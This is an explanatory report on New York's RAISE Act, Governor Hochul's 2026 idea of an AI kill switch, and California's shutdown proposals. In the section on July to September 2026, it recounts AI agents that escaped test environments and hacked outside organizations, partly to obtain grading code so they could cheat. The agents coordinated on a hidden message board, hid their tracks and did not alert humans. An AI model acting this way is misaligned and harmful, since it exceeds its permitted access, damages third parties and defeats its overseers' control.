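# Governor Hochul's September 2026 proposal to study an AI kill switch for New York

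## New York's AI safety law and the events that raised the question of a shutdown

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office that will administer it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act does not currently require such safeguards.

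Under the act, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The threshold is a proxy for capability, since models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Most of the act's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

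"Kill switch" is a looser term, and the act does not define it. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes it as an emergency mechanism for isolating or switching off an advanced model that is acting out of control. Under that description, either the company or the state could control the switch, and it could stop a single misbehaving copy of a model or every copy the company runs.

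### The bill that passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both New York City Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, which the Senate passed on June 12, 2025. In *The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to have a safety plan*, Gounardes (2025) compared using a powerful AI without basic safeguards to putting a child in a car without seatbelts or airbags.

The strongest clause barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something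 that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer that broke this rule, or any of the bill's other safety duties, faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction. WXXI News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* reported that such an order could have prevented a model's release. Bores defended the rule by citing the tobacco companies, which learned before anyone else that cigarettes cause cancer and kept selling them. He argued that a company should not release a model if its own tests show an unreasonable risk.

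The June bill gave the state some power over a dangerous model, but that power was slow and partial. An injunction would require a lawsuit and a judge's approval. The bill's definition of "deploy" also excluded training and evaluation, so its ban on deployment did not cover a model still being tested inside a laboratory, a gap that would matter a year later.

The bill did not require a kill switch. No clause obliged a developer to shut a model down or to keep the ability to do so, which matches a TechCrunch report that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relayed in June 2025. The closest provision required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which a company might have met with a shutdown procedure or by other means. An earlier State Senate version was stricter in other respects, with yearly outside audits and protections for employees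 who raise an alarm, but lawmakers removed both before the vote. That version had no shutdown clause either, so there was none for Hochul's staff to negotiate away. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did have one.

### How the bill became a different law

The industry objected early. WSHU's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions, instead of a blanket law on the models themselves. By December the lobbyists had turned to the release bar, which they called vague and likely to stifle innovation. A political fund with $100 million in pledges from people in the tech industry ran an advertisement against the bill, while a group of parents pressed Hochul to sign it with as few changes as possible.

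Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with language that followed SB 53, the AI transparency law California had adopted that September, almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. Neither side would move for a time, but they settled on a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on condition that lawmakers then pass a second law changing it. Berman and Oberfield (2025) note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used chapter amendments as an alternative to the veto.

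Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but accounts differ on which text she signed. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes an act that already included the changes to the June bill. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that she signed the June text based on a promise to amend it in the new year. The amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, supports the second account because it repeals and replaces the article that the June bill had created.

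The new article has no ban on release and does not provide for injunctions. The maximum fines are a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the test for which companies count as large is now based on revenue instead of computing. The change excludes from that category AI companies that have raised a lot of venture capital but sold very little. City & State New York adds that the old test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, whose revenues are generally lower. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report critical safety incidents, but the fines apply only to large companies.

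The sponsors did win stricter incident reporting than California's SB 53 requires. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and according to City & State New York, the duty begins only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York allows 72 hours, starting when a company learns of an incident or learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the shorter deadline among the marked departures from the California law. It also cites the rulemaking power New York gave to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* notes that California's law is stronger on one point, its clearer protection for whistleblowers.

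A short deadline helps only if the event is one that a company has to report, and here the sponsors lost ground. The June bill listed four kinds of "safety incident" short of actual critical harm:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
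- unauthorized use

Under the earlier version, an event could count without anyone being hurt if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, even if the only damage is to property. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

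### What the final law requires, and whether it can stop a model

Under the chapter amendment, in the New York State Senate's print, a large frontier developer must do the following:

- Publish a safety framework, and comply with it. The framework has to describe in detail how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to critical safety incidents.
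- Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments.
- Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the new office, which has the name Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
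- Send DIGIT a summary, every three months or on another schedule that the office accepts, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.
- Register by filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The June bill set the casualty threshold at 100, so the final text is stricter on this one point. The definition also explicitly includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

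Under the statute, the quarterly summaries cover only catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. The state's list of duties, repeated in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, leaves out this limit and refers only to assessments of catastrophic risks. The summaries are still useful to a regulator, because the public has no other view of what a company does with a model before release. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

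None of these duties lets the state stop a model because it is dangerous. The closest provision is the registration clause, which forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. But the clause concerns paperwork and fees, and gives DIGIT no ground for turning away a company whose model is unsafe. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the law's top tier.

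The law could indirectly enforce a shutdown procedure, but only if a company chose to include one in its framework. The framework must cover the company's response to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Such a developer could owe up to $1 million for a first violation if it included a shutdown procedure and then ignored it.

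DIGIT may make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the additional requirements that the statute mentions all concern reporting and publication, and an order to build a shutdown mechanism would go far beyond those. The act also preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could perhaps still sue under another statute and ask a judge to halt something, as would be possible if the act had never passed.

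### July to September 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share AI models and code. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, running them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both of which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. They got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems, where, according to OpenAI's first account, they were looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity and stopped it on the company's servers. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers'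 access to it.

Outside investigators then found that the incident was larger than it first appeared. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. One agent led about 700 others. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Most of the agents seem to have been seeking the source code of the software that would grade them, since they already had a way to cheat on the test itself.

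The investigators wrote that the agents' motives varied and were sometimes unclear. They had limited data and relied heavily on AI to sift it. Several researchers told NPR that they worried more about another part of the episode, in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has published little about that part and did not bring in outsiders to examine it.

Other cases came out over the following weeks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reviewed about 141,000 test sessions and announced at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. AP's *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked 3 Organizations During Testing* (2026) reported that two of the three had not noticed. On September 9 the company added a fourth case, from January, that its first review had missed. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* also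 recounts a Reuters finding that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed until Reuters reported it. In late July, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test by the British government's AI Security Institute, as Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*.

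It is far from clear that OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if the RAISE Act had been in force in July. According to NPR, the OpenAI incidents fell below the threshold of California's law, on which New York's was based. The published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion, so three of New York's four categories would not apply. The fourth concerns deceiving the developer. CNA reports that the agents often tried to cover their tracks, so the break-in arguably fits that category, though a company's lawyers could dispute this. The bill's June 2025 wording would have covered the break-in more clearly, because it listed both a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls. That version's bar on release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened while the models were being evaluated.

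Until September this was mostly a matter for specialists and investigators. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced in a series of posts that he was leaving the industry. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But Coxon's posts were the ones that spread, and lawmakers of both parties responded to them.

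On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but wrote that the "details need working through". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

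Amodei called for slower AI development, not a shutdown. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees, the only step he promised to take without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Evaluators with that access might notice agents misbehaving before the company did, but neither promise gave a government a way to stop the agents. By then more than 15 states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom ordered his agencies to study a kill switch, and Hochul raised the idea for New York the following Monday.

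## What Hochul said on September 21, 2026

Hochul spoke at a news conference in Manhattan, in the week that the United Nations General Assembly met in the city. The news conference was for the rollout of the RAISE Act, and she raised the kill switch as something the state might add to the law later. Spangler, who covered the event for the Long Island newspaper Newsday, names four people who joined her: the act's two sponsors, Gounardes and Bores; Attorney General Letitia James, who can seek fines under it; and Marc Gilman, the new hire.

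### The formal announcement

Gilman became a deputy director of DIGIT, responsible for implementing the act. He previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches at Fordham University's law school. WRFA, a local radio station, reported that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law and that more full-time employees would join DIGIT in the coming weeks and months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, to pay for computer systems and a team, and adds that the state had not said how large the office would eventually be.

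The state also said developers would start registering in November. James warned at the event that companies could face civil penalties if they broke the law, according to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site.

The announcement was vague about new rules. WRFA's report, most of which seems to follow the state's written text, says only that Hochul would explore ways to build on the RAISE Act in the coming months. It does not mention a kill switch. Neither does the one-line caption to CBS News' television report *N.Y. Gov. Hochul announces new measures to advance AI safety*, which says that the steps will build on the act. The sentence that Infobae quotes from the official release is about disclosure, which is already an aim of the act. It says that when companies build technology this powerful, people deserve to know what the companies are doing to keep it safe.

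Her spoken remarks were sharper, and the remarks reporters quoted at length were mostly about the federal government. She called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". WRFA also quotes her mocking him for saying "one high IQ President" could manage the technology, and complaining that Republican leaders in Congress had "left town early". She defended the state law as a way to ensure technological progress "does not come at our own peril".

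Hochul had said some of this in a written statement on September 9, the day after Coxon's resignation posts. WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026) reproduces the statement. In it, she said that government had a responsibility to act when the people building the most powerful AI systems were sounding the alarm, and she used nearly the same line against Trump on September 21. She also praised New York's standard for transparency and accountability in the earlier statement, and said that states could not solve the problem alone. Between the two dates, Amodei published his essay and Newsom ordered his study.

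### Five accounts of the kill switch

Hochul seems to have mentioned the kill switch either in her speech or in her answers to reporters, but the accounts do not make clear which. They also differ on how much she committed the state to.

Spangler's article says that the state could "investigate" safeguards like a kill switch, but the summary line Newsday attached to the page says that it could "require" them. In *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, Edwards (2026) wrote for the news site Hell Gate that the state was already looking at ways to strengthen the act, including "exploring the possibility" of kill switches. Clark (2026) used the most tentative wording in a state politics newsletter, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, writing that the state "could next consider" them.

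The other two accounts are in translation. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported that Hochul would study whether AI systems need an emergency shutdown mechanism as a safeguard beyond the existing law. Infobae wrote that the state government was analyzing possible extensions of the law, including kill switches.

| Account | What the state would do | What the switch would do | Who would hold it |
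|---|---|---|---|
| Spangler | "Investigate" it (article) or "require" it (summary line) | No description | No holder named |
| Edwards | Explore the possibility | Turn off a model in an emergency | "AI companies or the government" |
| Clark, opening summary | Possibly consider it next | No description | No holder named |
| World Journal | Study whether it is needed | Shut down AI systems in an emergency | No holder named |
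| Infobae | Analyze adding it to the law | Isolate or switch off an advanced model that acts out of control | No holder named |

"Require" is almost certainly too strong. It appears only in Newsday's summary line, while the article itself and the other four accounts describe a kill switch as something to look into. Newsday first posted the story in the late morning and was still updating it that evening, so the summary line may be left over from an earlier version.

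The other wordings differ slightly on how definite the study was. Clark and the text of Spangler's article describe a study that might happen, World Journal describes one that Hochul said she would carry out, and Edwards and Infobae write as if the state had already begun. Some of the difference may come from translation, or from reporters combining the kill switch with the written promise to explore ways to build on the RAISE Act. Infobae is also imprecise in calling the act the first law of its kind in the country, since California's SB 53 came before it. All five accounts support the weakest reading, that Hochul named a kill switch as one thing New York might examine.

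Little of the reported wording is demonstrably Hochul's. Clark's summary and Edwards's opening sentence put "AI kill switches" in quotation marks, and Spangler does the same with "kill switch", but the reporters chose the verbs around the phrase. Edwards quotes her saying that AI is "changing at warp speed" and that the state must try to get ahead of it, but the remark follows a description of DIGIT's powers and could apply to any new rule.

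Two of the articles also put her remark next to more specific proposals that were not hers. Spangler mentions the kill switch immediately before Newsom's plans and a bill in Congress that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a system down. Spangler does not report that Hochul endorsed the bill, though a reader could easily mistake its terms for hers. Clark's headline pairs kill switches with the TERMINATOR Act, a state bill that the newsletter lists separately under new bills.

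### Who would hold the switch

Of the five articles, only Edwards's identifies who would control a kill switch. Edwards writes that kill switches "would give AI companies or the government" the ability to turn off a model in an emergency. This explanation is in the reporter's own words, not in a quotation, and reads as a definition for people new to the term. Infobae also adds its own definition but doesn't specify who would have control.

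There is therefore no good evidence that Hochul said who would control a kill switch. Even if Edwards was paraphrasing her, the "or" leaves the choice open. If companies held the switch, the state would need a rule requiring them to build it, test it and use it in defined circumstances. A government switch would need more: an official with the power to order a shutdown, a way to enforce the order, and probably a way for companies to challenge it. The RAISE Act contains none of these provisions.

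### Her answer about the weakened law

A questioner at the news conference asked Hochul whether she regretted softening the RAISE Act. World Journal reports that she did not answer directly, but said there was still room to strengthen the law and the state could act in the next legislative session.

This is the closest she came to giving a timetable, though she was talking about the law in general, not a kill switch. The regular session opens in January, the same month the act takes effect. Her mention of the legislature also fits the limits of DIGIT's rulemaking power, since requiring a shutdown mechanism would almost certainly take a new law.

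### "The specter of needing a kill switch"

The fullest known quote from Hochul on the subject appeared on October 2 in WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. "This is uncharted territory", she said, adding that no state or country had ever "faced the specter of needing a kill switch".

WXXI News does not say when she made the remark. Its article covers Hochul's meeting with her FutureMeet Commission, which is studying how AI affects jobs in the state. CBS News' *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations* (2026) dates that meeting to Tuesday, September 29, so she most likely made the remark then. But WXXI's article quotes it directly after a sentence about registration under the RAISE Act, and later repeats the promise to expand the act in the coming months. Both were part of the September 21 announcement, so the remark could be from that day.

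Taken literally, the claim is doubtful. California's legislature thought a shutdown requirement was necessary in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, and Newsom ordered his study before Hochul first raised the idea in public. She may have meant that no government had faced this as a present danger, which is easier to defend after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Either way, she gave the reason a state might want a kill switch but did not say that New York will have one.

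### What she left unspecified

Hochul announced no bill and issued no order, and nothing in the accounts of September 21 indicates that she directed any agency to begin work on a kill switch. In July she had used an executive order to impose a year-long moratorium on building the large data centers that run AI. Newsom had used an order for his own study three days before her news conference.

Hochul also did not say who would conduct the study. DIGIT would be the natural choice, because it must publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the RAISE Act, and Edwards notes that it can propose laws and regulations. But on September 21 its only full-time employee was the deputy director she had just introduced, whose job was to get the existing law running by January. The FutureMeet Commission is a less likely candidate. WXXI News reports that the commission will propose policies by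 the end of December, but WXXI's examples are job training and placement, support for small businesses, and job quality.

She also did not say what event would justify a shutdown. The RAISE Act's definitions would make poor triggers. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only after a death or injury, so a switch tied to that definition would have been useless during the Hugging Face break-in. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that has not yet happened, but whoever held the switch would have to judge, during a fast-moving event, whether harm on that scale was foreseeable.

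Hochul also did not define what the switch would stop. A switch that covered only products on sale, for example, would not have applied to the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but many of those models also serve people elsewhere. Cutting off users in New York would do little about an agent attacking a company in another state, while shutting a model down completely would let New York decide whether people elsewhere could use it.

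Hochul set no deadline beyond "the coming months" and the next session. On November 10, when she founded a research center on AI safety, she still promised only to explore more ways to strengthen the state's AI laws (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Two weeks later, she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026).

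## California: a vetoed shutdown rule and Newsom's order to study one

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before Hochul raised the idea in New York. The bill, SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies to be able to shut down their largest AI models. Newsom vetoed it, but it is still the only shutdown rule that either state's legislature has passed. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered a study of such a rule.

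### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and bills, reproduces the text. Before starting to train a "covered model", a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
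- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled, which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with a limited amount of computing

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the computing thresholds with its own.

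The RAISE Act has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but pairs it with a threshold for the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore have needed a shutdown mechanism under SB 1047 but would be exempt from most of the RAISE Act's duties.

The clause required developers to have the mechanism ready before training began, whether or not they ever released the model. It would therefore have covered OpenAI's unreleased research prototype, if the prototype was large enough, whereas New York's June 2025 ban on deployment would not have.

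The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, but the clause gave no official the power to order one. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, so vague conditions would probably not have been enough. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full one on request and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

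Shutting down a model can itself do harm if, for example, a hospital or a power company depends on it. SB 1047 addressed this in one sentence, which would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The sentence did not exempt models that such systems relied on. It also gave no guidance on how to weigh a certain disruption against a possible catastrophe, so the developer would have had to decide that itself, perhaps very quickly.

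An April draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required a developer to keep the shutdown capability only until the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which depended on whether the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The final text dropped the exemption, which made the rule stricter but also easier to apply, since it no longer depended on anyone's judgment of what a new model could do.

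### Copies outside the developer's control

Some companies publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A duty to stop every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models, so open-weight developers had good reason to object to any rule that imposed one.

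The words "controlled by a developer" in the final text largely meet that objection. A company that had published a model would have needed to be able to stop its own copies and training runs, but not anyone else's copies.

Other duties in SB 1047 would have covered outside copies, however. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An open-weight developer would have had to judge before release what others might do with modified copies, which it could not recall later. Responsibility would have shifted only if another person or company fine-tuned a copy past the thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost, which would have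 made them the developer of a new covered model.

Because of the limit, the shutdown clause also did not require developers to be able to stop copies of a model if thieves took its weights or it copied itself onto outside computers. Developers probably would have had no way to stop those copies. SB 1047 would have required them to report such events if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its list of reportable incidents closely matches the one in New York's June 2025 bill, whose sponsors seem to have borrowed the list but not the shutdown clause.

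### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Several of the largest AI developers fiercely opposed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But more than 100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign it, according to PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to legislators, he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Windows Central's *California Governor vetos AI safety bill* quotes his further complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether anyone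 was using the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

Newsom also wanted better evidence. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes him as saying he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

None of these reasons is specific to the shutdown clause. The complaint about model size applied equally to every other duty in the bill, and Newsom had apparently dropped it within a year, since he signed SB 53 in 2025 with a threshold that was also 10^26 operations. The call for evidence was the stronger argument in 2024, when supporters of a kill switch could not point to anything like the Hugging Face break-in. Windows Central reports that Wiener replied that the veto let large companies keep building powerful models without government regulation.

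On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a new law expanding the work of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2024), the office that would help study the kill switch two years later. He then convened a group of AI researchers and other experts, whose final report in June 2025 did not include a shutdown requirement. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law. The Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. California had no rule requiring OpenAI to be able to stop its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

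### The executive order of September 18, 2026

On the evening of September 16, Newsom told Politico that he was considering a special legislative session, executive action or steps by agencies under their existing powers. In the interview, reprinted by California Political Review as *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), he said that "we were on this" after the Hugging Face incident. He had been talking to legislative leaders, safety advocates and representatives of the AI laboratories.

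Two days later Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its opening paragraphs cite apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. They also repeat the veto message's figure that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, this time alongside an argument that regulation and growth are compatible.

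Newsom's order asks experts whether a law requiring a kill switch for frontier models would be technically workable and have the intended effect, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. An independent organization would have to verify continually that the switch worked.

The governor's press release was more emphatic than the order. The version in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) said the experts were to recommend changes in the law that would "advance the creation" of a kill switch, which makes it sound as if Newsom had already decided to have one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* is closer to the order, noting that companies do not yet have to install anything and that the idea goes back to the full shutdown in SB 1047.

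Newsom said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", in remarks quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. He wanted the experts to work out exactly what the term meant.

The order's main addition to the 2024 version is an independent check on the switch. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have reviewed a company's compliance with its safety duties once a year, and the shutdown capability would have been one item among many. The order contemplates continual testing of the switch by what California calls an independent verification organization.

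Earlier in September, Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for those organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The order speeds up both laws by requiring the Government Operations Agency to publish its application requirements and criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027. Even if lawmakers required a kill switch immediately, companies might not find a state-approved organization to test it before the middle of 2027.

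Newsom also asked for advice on three related changes:

- placing a designated verification organization inside each frontier company's laboratories to conduct regular audits
- having such organizations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file with the state
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack

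The wider definition is closely tied to the shutdown question, because officials can hardly decide whether to stop a model if nobody has told them it is out of control. According to CalMatters, California's current law generally requires a report only when there are deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. New York's law has nearly the same gap.

The order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16, a little over eight weeks, to make the recommendations in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. On September 23, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four outside advisers. Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on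 AI alignment and on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

The group had more experience in policy and governance than in building frontier models, though the announcement said it would consult leading technical researchers. Only Goldman's statement mentioned shutdown. He listed whether a model can be "reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

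### What the agency recommended in November

The agency finished on time. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Newsom promoted the recommendations two days later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

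In September, Newsom's office described a shutoff that companies would have to develop. The November report recommends that requirement and also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Companies would need protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and someone would have to verify those protocols. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes this as a duty to demonstrate that a model can be shut down. That is more demanding than SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a shutdown capability but not specifically to demonstrate it.

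According to UA.News, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction, but the model would stay off unless a court intervened. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. After every shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

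New York's original RAISE bill would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge before a shutdown, whereas the California approach would let the state act first and require the company to persuade a judge before restarting. The California approach is far more useful to the state during an attack that unfolds over hours or days, but it is riskier for the company, which would lose service and perhaps customers even if a judge later found that officials had been wrong.

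| | SB 1047 (2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a shutdown | The developer | The developer, or the state in an emergency |
| When | Under conditions that the developer writes into its safety protocol | For a state order, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Verification of shutdown protocols, and independent testing throughout a model's development and use |
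| Limits on a shutdown | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure | Least restrictive measures, an end once the danger has passed, and court review |
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it | Not binding unless the legislature acts |

Accounts differ on when the state could use this power. Jefferson Public Radio writes that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, says it would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" do so. The UA.News summary does not mention the developer's failure as a condition.

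A company that refuses to shut down its model is still able to obey an order backed by a fine or a court, but a company that has lost control of its model may not be. An order to the developer would then achieve little, and officials would need some way to reach whoever runs the computers where the model is operating.

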